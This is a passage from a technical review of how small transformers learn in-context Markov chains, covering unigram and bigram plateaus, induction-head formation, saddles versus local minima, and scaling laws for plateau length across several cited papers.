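The published experiment is much better. It uses Markov chains with doubly stochastic transition matrices, whose columns as well as rows sum to one, so all symbols are equally common in the long run. One group of networks trained only on these chains. The other trained on a mixture in which a quarter of the sequences came from chains whose matrices have identical rows, for which the unigram strategy is best. The plot's horizontal axis counts only the doubly stochastic sequences, so at every point the second group had seen as many of them as the first group, plus the extra sequences from the chains with identical rows.

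The second group took longer to learn. In the four-symbol version that Edelman and colleagues describe in their blog post, both groups trained on the same doubly stochastic sequences for each of ten random seeds, and the curves include 95 percent confidence intervals. The extra data delayed the induction head but also seemed to lower the final loss a little.

This design keeps the informative sequences fixed, so the strength of the dependence cannot explain the difference. Simple dilution is not an obvious explanation either. If the batch size was the same in both groups, each update in the mixed runs contained three quarters as many informative sequences, but those runs made a third more updates to reach the same point on the axis. These two effects would cancel in plain gradient descent, but this is less certain with AdamW because it rescales the updates.

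*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) mixed chains in which each token depends on the previous one with chains in which each token depends on the previous three. As the share of simpler chains grew, the network needed more steps to learn the statistics of the complex ones, and when the share was large enough, it made bigram-like predictions instead. Larger batches partly offset this dilution because each step then included more of the complex sequences.

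The mixture experiment is good evidence that data suited to single-token counting delay pair counting. It is weaker evidence that the network's own unigram solution causes the plateau, because the extra sequences may also directly hinder learning of the induction head. When the rows of a chain's transition matrix are identical, every token in the context helps estimate the distribution of the next one, so a head that counts only what followed matching tokens discards useful observations. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of already having a fairly good unigram solution.

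### Two gradient steps in a minimal model

To explain the stages, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to two sets of weights. The vector v has one entry for each distance and determines how much the first layer copies from that many tokens back. The matrix W has one entry for each pair of symbols and is used to score the tokens copied to each earlier position against the last token. The second layer has no softmax, so it simply adds each position's score to the total for the token at that position. If v selects only the previous token and W is the identity matrix, these totals are the bigram counts. If all the entries of W are equal, they amount to unigram counts.

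Lemma 3.1 in the first version follows two steps of gradient descent for two symbols, starting with every entry of W and v equal to the same constant. After the first step, the diagonal entries of W have grown about four times as much as the others. The coefficients, averaged over the uniform prior, are 0.045 for the diagonal entries and 0.011 for the others.

This bias towards the diagonal comes at first from how common each symbol is in a sequence, rather than from pairs. While the first layer averages over many tokens, a common symbol is likely to be the last token and to make up a large part of the averages. The gradient therefore favours matching the last token with the averages, since this helps the model predict that common symbols will be common again. If all symbols in a chain are equally common, the leading part of this gradient disappears.

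The first step also changes v, but not usefully. With W uniform, it doesn't matter which token the first layer copies, so the gradient on v mostly reflects how many positions can look back a given distance. For 100 tokens, the entry for the previous token grows about 2 percent less than the entry for the current token. If the step on W is small, the network now has nearly uniform scores and a preference for the current token, which makes it a unigram predictor.

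The useful signal for the first layer comes at the second step. Now that W favours matches, copying the previous token raises the votes of positions that followed an earlier copy of the last token. The part of the gradient due to the diagonal has a coefficient of 0.125 for the previous token and 0.102 for the current one, so the entry for the previous token overtakes the rest in long sequences. (The paper's final expression for the first number has a sign error in one term, and 0.125 uses the sign from the same integral earlier in the appendix.)

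In Nichani and colleagues' theory, the second layer starts with a small multiple of the identity matrix, and the first layer then learns. The minimal model suggests where this diagonal could come from.

The first version also claims that two steps are enough to reach the bigram solution, under strong assumptions:

- There are two symbols, and the result holds in the limit of long sequences.
- The loss is a margin loss, which penalises every wrong symbol whose score is not far enough below the correct one. The margin is so large that the penalty never switches off, which makes the loss linear in the scores.
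- The first step uses the uniform prior, but the second uses only symmetric chains whose repeat probability is close to one half.
- Weight decay in the second step wipes out the old weights, so that only the new gradient remains.

The published version drops most of these. Its Proposition 3.1 uses the cross-entropy loss, puts a softmax in the first layer, and starts both W and v at zero. The data stay the same between the steps and can be either two-symbol chains from the uniform prior or the mixture of doubly stochastic and identical-row chains with any fixed number of symbols.

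When W is zero, the output is zero regardless of what the first layer copies, so the first gradient on v is zero. The second step favours the previous token. The model has then partly learned the bigram solution. It outputs a weighted sum of bigram and unigram counts, and with the paper's constants, the bigram counts get about three quarters of the weight when there are two symbols.

For the mixture, practically all of the first gradient on W comes from the chains with identical rows, where unigram counting is optimal, and practically all of the second gradient on v comes from the doubly stochastic chains. The chains with identical rows therefore start the second layer's learning in this model, even though they slowed the full transformer in the delay experiment. They are not strictly necessary, because the diagonal still grows in the first version's calculation for symmetric chains, but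 more slowly by a factor of the sequence length.

The published proof uses two large steps with separately chosen learning rates, which do not amount to a plateau. It requires a much larger step for v than for W, which is consistent with the first layer learning more slowly. The main text of the first version mistakenly reverses this, but its appendix agrees with the published proof. In the first version's experiments, the minimal model had no softmax and spent little or no time near the unigram solution. The revised model has a softmax in the first layer and clearly learns in two stages. The softmax may explain the difference, but other things changed as well.

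### A preference for odd distances

Only the previous token is useful in a Markov chain, but partway through training the first layer also attends more to tokens three, five or seven positions back. Edelman and colleagues first found this pattern in the gradient of the minimal model and then saw it in real transformers. In a run with two symbols, the pattern was visible after 64,000 sequences, before the network reached its final attention pattern.

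This happens because eigenvalue moments cancel, as described in the previous section. Repeating and alternating chains push the first layer in the same direction at odd distances and in opposite directions at even distances.

The cancellation is not exact in Edelman and colleagues' model, because the gradient also weights each chain by its symbol frequencies. Their appendix gives second-step coefficients of 0.011 for the current token, 0.034 for one token back and −0.002 for two. The same integral gives about 0.014 for three and −0.001 for four. The token three places back therefore has the second-largest coefficient, just as it had the second-highest score in the theory of Nichani and colleagues. Once the second layer is sharp, only the previous token improves the predictions, and the softmax suppresses the rest.

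The published version is more cautious about this than the first, saying only that a careful analysis of the second step should recover the pattern, which is probably related to the moments of the eigenvalues. The coefficients above support that for two symbols.

### Later results on the stages

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced the same stages in larger networks with feedforward layers, trained on a fixed set of ten-state chains. When the set was large enough, the network first matched the unigram predictor and then moved abruptly to the bigram predictor. They identified these stages by measuring the KL divergence between the network's output and each predictor, not only from the shape of the loss curve.

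Gibson and colleagues correct the minimal model's account of how the first layer starts to learn. In that model, the first layer affects the output only through the second, but in a real transformer the residual stream also carries the first layer's output directly to the prediction. They kept this direct path in their own simplified model and found that it weakly pushes the first layer towards the previous token even before the second layer has learned anything.

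The push exists because, averaged over random chains, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to match the state just before the current one. For ten states and uniformly random rows, the relevant sum of probabilities exceeds its baseline by about 0.08. For two states, the same formula gives 1/6, which is again the average of λ².

To test this, Gibson and colleagues resampled the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the short-range correlation but leaves the rest of the sequence intact. Attention to the previous state grew in proportion to training time in the original task, but with the square of training time after the change, as the theory predicts if the first layer relies on the second for its signal. Edelman and colleagues' claim that the first layer has no signal of its own is therefore true of their minimal model but not of transformers in general.

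The unigram stage may be more than an obstacle, because it can help to build the induction head even if extra unigram data delay it. On the plateau, the direct path is one of several that together produce the unigram prediction. This path plays no part in the final solution, but it supplies the main push towards attending to the previous token.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data, and says that they did not explore changes in the prior. The second point is a little unfair, since Edelman and colleagues' networks trained only on doubly stochastic chains also did well on the full distribution. Small transformers also get close to the optimum on much larger alphabets, though they don't reach it. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) looked at the end of training instead of the stages, on chains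 with up to 64 symbols. For two kinds of 64-symbol chain, the predictions of two-layer transformers were at most 0.124 and 0.087 bits per token worse than the best possible ones, and four layers cut both gaps to less than 0.05.

Whether a network plateaus at a simpler predictor depends on the data. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the fourth token of sequences from random grammars, which build each sequence from a tree of rules. With dense grammars, the loss reached the best value achievable from the third token alone and stayed there while training time grew roughly a thousandfold. The loss went straight from that of a uniform guess to the optimum when the grammars were sparse. These sequences are not Markov chains, so the result does not contradict Edelman and colleagues.

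## Why the gradient nearly vanishes at simpler predictors

On a plateau, training improves the network very slowly, even though better weights exist. Varre and colleagues explain this by showing that the gradient of the population loss is almost zero at certain weights that implement a simpler counting method. With those weights, the network still makes errors on nearly every sequence, but the errors cancel when averaged over all sequences.

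### How the errors cancel

The argument starts from a formula for the gradient, Lemma 3.1 in the paper. Let q(s) be the probability that the network gives to symbol s as the next token, and p(s) the true probability given the whole sequence so far. The derivative of the loss with respect to any weight θ is

E[ Σ (q(s) − p(s)) × ∂ log q(s)/∂θ ],

summed over the symbols and averaged over tables and sequences. The factor q(s) − p(s) is the prediction error. The other factor measures how much a small change in θ changes the log of the predicted probability. Statisticians call it the score function, but "sensitivity" avoids confusion with attention scores.

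Differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives only the part of the formula with p(s). The part with q(s) is the derivative of the sum of the predicted probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its derivative is zero.

Suppose there are two symbols, A and B, and each token depends on the previous two. Suppose also that B follows A A with probability 0.9 and follows B A with probability 0.4. In the long run, the token before an A is then another A 40 percent of the time. A network that uses only the last token predicts best after an A by giving B a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6.

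| Last two tokens | Share of sequences ending in A | True probability of B | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A | 40% | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| B A | 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |

Suppose a weight makes B more likely whenever the last token is A. Increasing it improves the prediction after A A and worsens it after B A. The errors, weighted by how often each context occurs, are −0.12 and +0.12, so the gradient on this weight is zero. A weight that raised the probability of B only after A A would have a nonzero gradient. The gradient can therefore vanish completely only if the network has no weight that distinguishes the two contexts.

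Proposition 3.2 generalises this. It has two conditions:

- the sensitivity of every weight depends only on the table and the last few tokens;
- the prediction equals the true probability given the table and those same tokens.

Under these conditions the gradient is exactly zero. If we group the sequences from one table by their last few tokens, the sensitivity is constant within each group. Each group therefore contributes its sensitivity times its average error to the gradient, and that average is zero because the prediction is right for the group as a whole.

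### Heads that are switched off

Varre and colleagues construct a simplified disentangled transformer that meets both conditions in a limit. Its first-layer attention depends only on position. For data in which each token depends on the previous n−1, the first layer has n−1 heads, and head h copies the token h places back. The second layer has a single head, which compares the copies at each earlier position with the last n−1 tokens of the sequence and adds a constant c to the position's score for every match. If c is large, nearly all the attention goes to positions where all n−1 tokens match. The average of the tokens at those positions is the n-gram estimator.

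A k-gram estimator with a smaller k needs only the first k−1 heads. Varre and colleagues switch off each of the other heads by zeroing its value matrix, so that it outputs nothing, and the second-layer weights that would multiply its output. On trigram data, leaving head 1 on and head 2 off gives the bigram estimator.

Gradient descent then gets no signal to switch head 2 back on. If only its value matrix changes, the head writes an output that no weight reads. Changing only the reading weights or only the head's attention has no effect either, because the head still writes nothing. The product uv behaves the same way at u = v = 0. Its derivatives with respect to u and v are v and u, so both are zero, although increasing u and v together increases the product.

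The active heads could also keep the gradient from nearly vanishing if their weights were sensitive to earlier tokens, but the softmax prevents this sensitivity. The derivative of an attention weight is proportional to the weight itself, so a position with almost no attention has almost no influence on the gradient. Only the matching positions have a significant influence, and they all follow the same k−1 tokens, which are the last k−1 tokens of the sequence. The tokens at the matching positions differ, but in a long sequence the table and the last k−1 tokens determine how often each symbol appears there.

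According to the proof, only the sensitivities of the second layer's key matrix do not shrink as c grows. This matrix can favour matching positions that hold a particular token, which makes that token more likely after a given ending. It therefore acts like the weight in the example above, and its gradient vanishes only because the errors cancel.

### The bound and its limits

Theorem 4.1 puts a number on "almost zero". At the k-gram construction, the length of the gradient is at most of the order of

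√c × E‖p̂ − p‖² + T √c e^(−c),

where T is the sequence length, p̂ is the k-gram estimator's prediction and p is the true distribution given the last k−1 tokens.

The term with p̂ − p is the estimation error. A network that counts matches in a finite sequence does not get the exact probabilities, so the errors do not cancel completely. This term goes to zero only as sequences become infinitely long. The term with e^(−c) arises because the softmax is not perfectly sharp, and it is easy to make small by increasing c. In the first layer, the last position of a 32-token sequence gives 83 percent of its attention to the correct token if c is 5, and 99.9 percent if c is 10.

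The paper states that the estimation error falls exponentially with T, which is too fast. The mean squared error of a frequency is inversely proportional to the number of observations, so the decay should be closer to 1/T. The appendix proves that the estimator converges but derives no rate. The proof also replaces the error with its square at one point without justification. The main conclusion still holds, because both terms go to zero even without the square when c grows as 2 log T. If c instead grows in proportion to T, as the paper suggests, the bound without the square does not go to zero.

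The theorem gives little information about the size of the gradient at the sequence lengths used in the experiments. In a sequence of 32 tokens with five symbols, the last token has about six earlier occurrences. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from six observations gives a typical error of 0.16. Varre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and add that it is unclear which estimator transformers learn from short sequences, even at the end of training.

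The theorem also applies to training on predictions at every position, but only the gradients from late positions become small. Early positions, where the network has seen few tokens, can still contribute to the overall gradient. An appendix sketches how to extend the result to a more ordinary transformer, which adds the heads' outputs and has a feedforward layer that computes logarithms.

### Parents at other distances

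The cancellation does not require the network to use the most recent tokens. Varre and colleagues point out that the sequence can be split into any two sets of tokens, one that the network uses and one that it ignores. So a network that ignores the last token and predicts correctly from the token two places before the target can also be at a near-stationary point. This brings the result closer to the hidden-graph task, where the parent can be anywhere.

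Such an estimator is harder for a transformer to represent. To match the token two places before the target, the second layer has to compare the token two places before each earlier position with the second-to-last token of the sequence. The final position holds only the last token, so a first-layer head has to copy the second-to-last one there. Varre and colleagues use one head for both jobs. It attends two places back from every position except the final one, where it attends one place back. This works only if all sequences have the same length, because the head's attention pattern depends on which position is final. Otherwise the network needs an extra head.

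### What trained networks do on the plateau

Varre and colleagues tested this argument in the trigram experiment mentioned in the previous section. They drew each row of the transition table from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. They used the theory's simplified transformer, with two first-layer heads, and trained it for 2^14 (16,384) steps at a learning rate of 0.01 with Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based.

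Both heads first attended evenly to all earlier tokens, then both attended to the previous token during the bigram plateau. The plateau ended when one head moved to the token before the previous one, and the loss fell to the trigram level. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports the same initial overlap between heads in a related Markov task.

The trained network therefore reached the bigram estimator with different weights from those in the main proof, where one head is on and the other is off. According to an appendix, the same proof applies by symmetry to a second construction, in which all the heads copy the previous token, but the appendix omits the calculation. Both arrangements seem to occur in an ordinary attention-only transformer with three symbols. On the bigram plateau, either both heads attended to the previous token, or one did while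 the other had not yet formed a clear pattern.

The paper also plots the length of the gradient during training. It was small on the plateaus and rose sharply at the transitions. This agrees with the theory but supports it only weakly, since almost any explanation of a flat loss curve involves a small gradient. The attention patterns are better evidence, because they show that the network was close to a solution of the predicted kind.

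A near-stationary point can exist without training ever passing close to it. Predicting from the last token and predicting from the token before it are equally good on average under the prior that Varre and colleagues use, and both can give near-stationary points. Yet in five runs with different random seeds, no network attended two places back before attending to the previous token. Varre and colleagues conjecture that attending to the previous token is easier to learn because the last token is already available at the final position, so the network has to copy only one of the two tokens it compares.

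Networks with feedforward layers skipped the bigram plateau. Their loss had only one intermediate plateau, at the unigram level, after which a single head attended to both relevant tokens. However, the sketched extension suggests that a bigram solution is near-stationary in networks of this general kind too. The theorem can explain why training is slow near a simpler solution, but predicting which solutions training will approach requires other information.

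### Saddle or minimum

The theorem does not prove that the near-stationary points are saddles, because it covers only first derivatives, which are also zero at minima. For the same reason, it does not predict how long training stays near such a point. That time depends on how steeply the loss falls away from the point and how close training comes to it.

Part of the curvature, which Varre and colleagues do not calculate, follows from their construction in the limit of long sequences and large c. Take the bigram construction on trigram data, and suppose the idle head attends two places back. The active head has already copied the second-to-last token to the final position. Let u be the size of the idle head's value matrix, and v the size of the second-layer weights that compare the idle head's output with that copied token. A matching position then gets an extra score of uv if the token before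 the match also agrees with the second-to-last token. To leading order, this changes the loss by −Guv, where G is positive whenever the ignored token affects the next one.

In the two-symbol example, G is 0.12 for sequences that end in A. Setting both u and v to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.0012, and setting one of them to −0.1 instead raises it by the same amount, so the point is a saddle. If the idle head spreads its attention over the whole past, the effect is weaker by a factor of about the sequence length.

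This calculation assumes that a single matrix is used to compare the tokens, as in the model of Nichani and colleagues. Varre and colleagues use separate query and key matrices, and the parts needed for the new comparison are zero in both. The extra score is then a product of three small numbers, uvw, and the loss changes by −Guvw. If all three are 0.1, the loss falls by only 0.00012. The point is still not a minimum, but the second derivatives along this route are also zero.

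The calculation does not cover the case where both heads copy the previous token. A result for ordinary two-layer networks suggests how such duplicates can produce a saddle. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) considers replacing one unit of a smaller network with several copies that divide its output weight among them. For certain ways of dividing the weight, the enlarged network is at a saddle if a matrix of second derivatives belonging to the original unit has a negative eigenvalue. When two copies move in opposite directions, their first-order effects on the loss can cancel, so whether the loss falls depends on the curvature. The proof does not cover attention heads, and applying it to them would first require checking the corresponding matrix.

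Direct measurements of curvature are rare. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports that the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, was negative during a plateau. In one setting it was about −0.005, while the largest was about 2.8. The loss therefore curved downwards in at least one direction, but about 560 times less strongly than it curved upwards in the most sharply curved direction, as it would at a very flat saddle. These measurements come from that paper's training task and are not evidence about the constructions of Varre and colleagues.

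### When the simpler predictor is a true minimum

A simpler predictor can also be a local minimum. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Attention with Markov* for a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and a feedforward layer. All their training sequences come from the same two-symbol Markov chain, so the network can store the transition probabilities in its weights instead of estimating them from each sequence.

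The chain switches from 0 to 1 with probability p and from 1 to 0 with probability q. When p + q is greater than 1, the eigenvalue λ = 1 − p − q from the earlier sections is negative, and the chain tends to alternate.

The bad local minimum exists if the chain alternates and the network uses weight tying. Weight tying, which is common in language models, uses the same vectors to encode the input tokens and to produce the output prediction. With two symbols, tying leaves a single vector e. The network adds e to a position's vector if the token there is a 1, and at the end it takes the dot product of the position's vector with e to get the log-odds that the next token is a 1. If e and the output weights of the attention and feedforward layers are all zero, the prediction doesn't depend on the input, and the network always gives 1 a probability of p/(p + q), its long-run frequency.

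Moving e slightly away from zero adds |e|² to the log-odds of a 1 following a 1. This is positive whatever direction e points, so the change can only make another 1 more likely. In an alternating chain, a 1 makes another 1 less likely, so the loss goes up. The feedforward layer could reverse the sign, but only with large weights, so small changes to its weights don't lower the loss.

Without weight tying, the output has its own vector a, and the term becomes the dot product of a and e. This can be negative, for example if a = −e, and then the loss falls. Makkuva and colleagues prove that the local minimum turns into a saddle. (Their written proof shows only that the Hessian is not positive definite, which is not enough for a saddle, but the matrix they give does have a negative eigenvalue.)

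At this point, both versions of the network make the same predictions and have a gradient of exactly zero. Both also satisfy the conditions of Varre and colleagues' Proposition 3.2, with a prediction that uses no tokens. But one version is at a minimum and the other is at a saddle, so an argument based only on the predictions and the gradient cannot show that a plateau will end.

Makkuva and colleagues saw this difference in training. With p = 0.5, q = 0.8 and sequences of 1,024 tokens, the tied network's loss settled at the level achieved by predicting from the long-run frequencies alone, which works out to 0.666. The untied network reached the optimum, 0.619. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, where symbols tend to repeat, the tied network also reached the optimum.

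*Local to Global* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the starting point also matters. It reduced the tied network to two numbers: e, the size of the token vector, and w, the strength of the feedforward layer. When the current token is 1, this model adds e²(1 + 2w|w|) to the log-odds that the next token is 1. The model can represent an alternating chain only when the factor in brackets is negative, which requires w to be below about −0.71.

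All settings with e = 0 are stationary points. They are local minima if w is above −0.71 for an alternating chain, or below −0.71 for a repeating chain. Bad minima therefore exist for both kinds of chain, which the earlier paper had left open. Training normally starts with all weights near zero. From there, gradient flow very probably ends at a bad minimum if the chain alternates and at the best solution if it repeats.

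The result carried over to the full one-layer network. On the chain with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, training from the usual small random weights ended at the loss of a predictor that uses only the long-run frequencies. Training reached the optimum when every entry of the token vector started at 0.5 and the feedforward layer's two weight matrices started at constant values of 1 and −1.

Adding layers changed the outcome without any special starting weights. In *Attention with Markov*, networks with two or more layers first stayed at the loss from predicting the long-run frequencies, then dropped to the optimal loss. This happened with and without weight tying, and for every kind of chain they learned. Makkuva and colleagues take this as a sign that depth changes the curvature in a way that makes escape easier, but they did not prove it. They say deeper networks may still have local minima, in which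 case gradient noise may have pushed these runs out of them.

Adding layers did not help when the next token depended only on the token before the current one. Networks of every depth that Makkuva and colleagues tried predicted the long-run frequencies when they could attend to the full sequence. This happened even for a repeating chain and after an extensive search over training settings. A one-layer network learned the rule when it could attend to at most about 50 recent tokens, but failed when it could attend to 100. Deeper networks needed an even shorter window.

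Makkuva and colleagues describe the failures as convergence to a bad local minimum, but their proof does not cover this case. A long plateau is just as plausible, as with Edelman and colleagues' single-head trigram networks. The signal that favours the parent weakens as the window grows, because attention starts out spread over more tokens.

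## What sets the length of a plateau

The length of a plateau depends on how fast the missing part of the solution grows and on how small it is at the start. The loss ½(1 − xy)², which has two weights, x and y, and is lowest when xy = 1, shows both effects.

Under gradient flow, x grows at the rate (1 − xy)y and y at the rate (1 − xy)x, so neither can grow while the other is zero. If both start at the same small number s, they stay equal and at first grow exponentially. They reach 0.5 after a time of about ln(0.5/s), which is 3.9 for s = 0.01 and 8.5 for s = 0.0001. (The exact times are 0.14 longer because growth slows as xy increases.) A smaller s lengthens the plateau but not the drop in the loss that follows. As x and y go from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss falls from 0.49 to 0.02, which takes 3.0 time units for both values of s.

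A product of three weights grows much more slowly. With the loss ½(1 − xyz)², each weight initially grows at a rate equal to the square of its size, so it takes a time of about 1/s − 2 to grow from s to one half. This time is 98 for s = 0.01 and 9,998 for s = 0.0001. The route out of the bigram construction of Varre and colleagues also depended on a product of three small numbers, so a network that starts very close to that construction could take a long time to leave it.

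### One relevant token among many

In attention, the attention scores and the weights that process what attention retrieves have to grow together. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) worked out how long this takes in a small regression task. Each sequence consists of T random d-dimensional vectors whose entries have variance 1/d. The target is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix W*. The model has one trainable score per position and a trainable matrix W. It averages the vectors, using the softmax of the scores as weights, and multiplies the result by W. To solve the task, it has to attend only to the last vector and make W equal to W*.

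All the scores and weights start at zero, and training follows gradient flow on half the mean squared error. If every column of W* has length 1, two numbers describe the whole run. One is w, the size of W in the direction of W*, which has to reach √d. The other is Δ, the last position's score minus the score of any other position. The attention to the last position is α = 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δ)), and the two numbers change as follows:

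dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

dΔ/dt = α(1 − α) × [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1)) ]

In each equation, the first term comes from the relevant vector and the second from the others. The output weight w starts at zero, so Δ does not change at first. w grows slowly because the relevant vector gets only 1/T of the attention. Once w is above zero, attending more to the last vector reduces the loss, and the extra attention makes w grow faster.

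For large T and d, the equations near the start simplify to

dw/dt = λ(1 + Δ) and dΔ/dt = λw, with λ = 1/(√d × T).

The solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δ = cosh(λt) − 1. For small λt, w is about λt and Δ is about half the square of that, so the output weight is ahead of attention. In this approximation the loss is ½(1 − λ sinh(2λt)). The escape time, at which the loss has fallen by a fraction ε, is about

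(√d × T / 2) × ln(ε × √d × T).

For d = 64, T = 512 and ε = 0.8, this gives about 16,600 time units. Doubling T to 1,024 gives about 36,000. (The paper's appendix has 2ε instead of ε in the logarithm, which is the more accurate approximation and raises the first figure to 18,000.)

The formula has the right dependence on √d × T, but it overestimates the time by a factor of about three. Zucchet and colleagues simulated the full equations and measured the time until the loss had fallen by the same 80 percent. Their results fit 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49, which is about 5,600 time units for d = 64 and T = 512, whereas the formula predicts 16,600. The linearised equations are far outside their valid range by then. They give a Δ of about 28 at that time, but the last vector already has nearly all the attention when Δ is 10.

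A calculation that is not in the paper removes most of the discrepancy. While α is small, it is close to e^Δ/T, so dw/dt = λe^Δ and dΔ/dt = λwe^Δ. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives Δ = w²/2. Under these equations, w diverges at time √(π/2) × √d × T, which is about 5,100 in the example.

This estimate has no logarithm, unlike the time for the product xy, which depends on how close to a stationary point the weights x and y start. Here the output weight has a gradient from the first step, so the plateau is long only because that gradient is small.

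Zucchet and colleagues also compared the two equations' predictions with stochastic gradient descent on the original model, using random starting weights, T = d = 256 and batches of 32 sequences. The loss, attention and output weight followed the predictions closely.

Zucchet and colleagues saw the same kind of plateau in an ordinary transformer, but its length scaled with different exponents. They trained a network of two layers, with four heads each, using the Adam optimizer. The relevant vector was at a random position in each sequence, and an extra input marked it. The number of steps on the plateau was fitted by 0.76 × d^1.29 × T^0.80. Doubling the sequence length T multiplied the plateau by 1.7, compared with 2.0 in the toy model, and doubling the dimension d multiplied it by 2.4, compared with 1.4.

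The exponents depend on the optimizer, the architecture and details of the task. When Zucchet and colleagues kept the relevant vector at one position throughout training, the exponent of T fell from 0.58 to 0.29. They suggest that position is an easier signal to learn from than the extra input. The toy model therefore gives the direction of each effect, but its exponents do not hold in other settings.

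### How repetition shortens the plateau

If the relevant vector appears B times in a sequence, uniform attention gives it B/T of the weight instead of 1/T. In the toy model, this divides the plateau's length by B, provided the copies are at the same positions in every sequence, because the model's scores depend only on position. In the transformer, the plateau's length scaled as B^-0.80, so four copies made it about a third as long.

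Repetition across sequences works differently. Suppose that, with probability p, the relevant vector is replaced by one particular vector that stays the same throughout training. The model learns the correct output for that vector sooner than for the rest. This is enough to increase attention to the relevant position, which then speeds up learning for all other vectors. According to Zucchet and colleagues' analysis, the length of the plateau is proportional to

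√d × T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

With d = 64, the plateau is 17 percent shorter for p = 0.1 and a quarter as long for p = 0.5. At p = 1 its length does not depend on the dimension, since there is only one vector to learn. Repetition shortened the plateau even when the researchers measured the loss on sequences without repetition. In the transformer, this kind of repetition also shortened the plateau, and more so in higher dimensions, but no power law fitted the results.

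The advantage is temporary because the other vectors appear less often during training, so the model takes longer to finish learning the correct output for them. The toy model still reaches the right solution eventually, but more realistic networks can also overfit to the repeated data.

Zucchet and colleagues found both the benefit and the drawback of repetition in an associative recall task, which requires an induction head. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens, a key followed by its value, and ends with one of the keys. The network has to give that key's value. Four-layer transformers learned to do this up to four times faster if the key appeared several times in the sequence, and up to twice as fast if some keys were more common across sequences.

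Too much repetition led the network to a different solution. If the final key appears several times, its value is the most frequent, so a network can answer correctly by picking the most common value without matching keys. This strategy fails on sequences without repetition. With heavy repetition, accuracy on those sequences began to rise only late in training, presumably because the training data still contained a few of them.

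### Why induction heads take longer in long contexts

Without repetition, the number of steps needed to reach 5 percent accuracy on the recall task grew as the 0.79th power of the vocabulary size and the 2.25th power of the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs therefore made the plateau almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent for the number of pairs is so high because two attention layers have to learn sharp patterns, and each contributes its own dependence on sequence length. The learning rate may also contribute, because they tuned it for each setting and report that harder settings needed smaller rates, which increases the number of steps.

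*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives an exponent of exactly 2 for a similar task. Each sequence contains N item-label pairs and ends with one of the items. The items and labels are random vectors. The item and label in each pair also carry matching random position codes, which let the first layer learn to connect them. The model is a disentangled transformer with two single-head layers, followed by a linear output layer. For D-dimensional vectors, it has 28D² weights.

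Only 19 numbers are needed to describe how these weights change. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that training uses the population loss, and that the data are isotropic, which means that rotating all the items, all the labels or all the position codes does not change their distribution. Under these assumptions, the average gradient cannot depend on any particular direction, so each block of a weight matrix stays zero, a multiple of the identity matrix, or a combination of the identity and the fixed matrix that links the two position codes in a pair. The 19 numbers are the coefficients of these matrices, with 3 in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

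In the experiments, only three of the 19 became large, and together they form the induction head:

- α, which makes each label attend to its own item in the first layer;
- β, which makes the final item attend to the label that has copied the same item;
- γ, which outputs the retrieved label.

When only these three numbers could change, the network learned in almost the same way, but slightly faster. After ordinary training with random batches, the full model's weights also had the predicted structure.

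The result about time applies only to the network with three trainable parameters. It assumes gradient flow, orthonormal vectors, and a final item that always comes from the last pair. Under these assumptions, γ reaches one half first, after a time proportional to N. β and then α follow, each after a time proportional to N². Simulations showed the same order and the same quadratic growth.

At the start, attention is uniform, so the second layer retrieves the average of everything in the sequence. The correct label is part of that average, which gives γ a gradient of order 1/N. But using the average barely reduces the loss, by only about 1.5 percent for 32 pairs under the theorem's assumptions.

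Once γ has grown, β has a gradient, but only of order 1/N², because the correct label gets only about 1/N of the second layer's attention and the first layer has copied only about 1/N of the matching item into that label. After β has grown, α has a much larger gradient and soon grows too. The factor β₀ in the first-layer gradient of Nichani and colleagues arises for a similar reason, since their first layer also depends on the second for its signal.

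### The same reduction for a wider class of tasks

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extended the reduction to tasks in which the next token depends on a list of short blocks. These include in-context n-grams and multi-hop tasks, where the result of one lookup is the key for the next. The number of dimensions grows with the number of layers and heads. For two layers with one head each and blocks of two tokens, there are 28 dimensions (4 for the first layer's attention, 16 for the second layer's and 8 for the output).

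The theorem assumes more structure in the data and the model than is usual in practice. Tokens that play the same role are interchangeable, blocks have random positions, and tokens too rare to memorise get new random vectors each time. The token and position vectors are orthogonal, and the value matrices are fixed so that each head writes to its own part of the residual stream. Under these conditions, weights that start in the low-dimensional space stay there. Musat and colleagues observed in their experiments that weights starting elsewhere move towards this space, but they do not prove it.

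Two further theorems describe how the data change the gradient for an induction head. Some tokens have a usual successor, which the network can memorise. Let r be the share of queries with a rare token and v the share of the remaining queries whose successor differs from the usual one. Once the network has memorised the usual successors, the gradient on the induction head is multiplied by r + (1 − r)v, because only queries with a rare token or an unusual successor still produce errors. If both shares are 0.1, this factor is 0.19. Under gradient flow, an induction head that started to form only after memorisation was complete would therefore take about five times as long to form.

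The other theorem shows that if the relevant block appears b times among many more irrelevant ones, the gradient is b times as large. This matches the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, where B copies divide the waiting time by B. However, both theorems are about the gradient at given weights. Musat and colleagues also do not extend the quadratic law to n-grams or multi-hop tasks.

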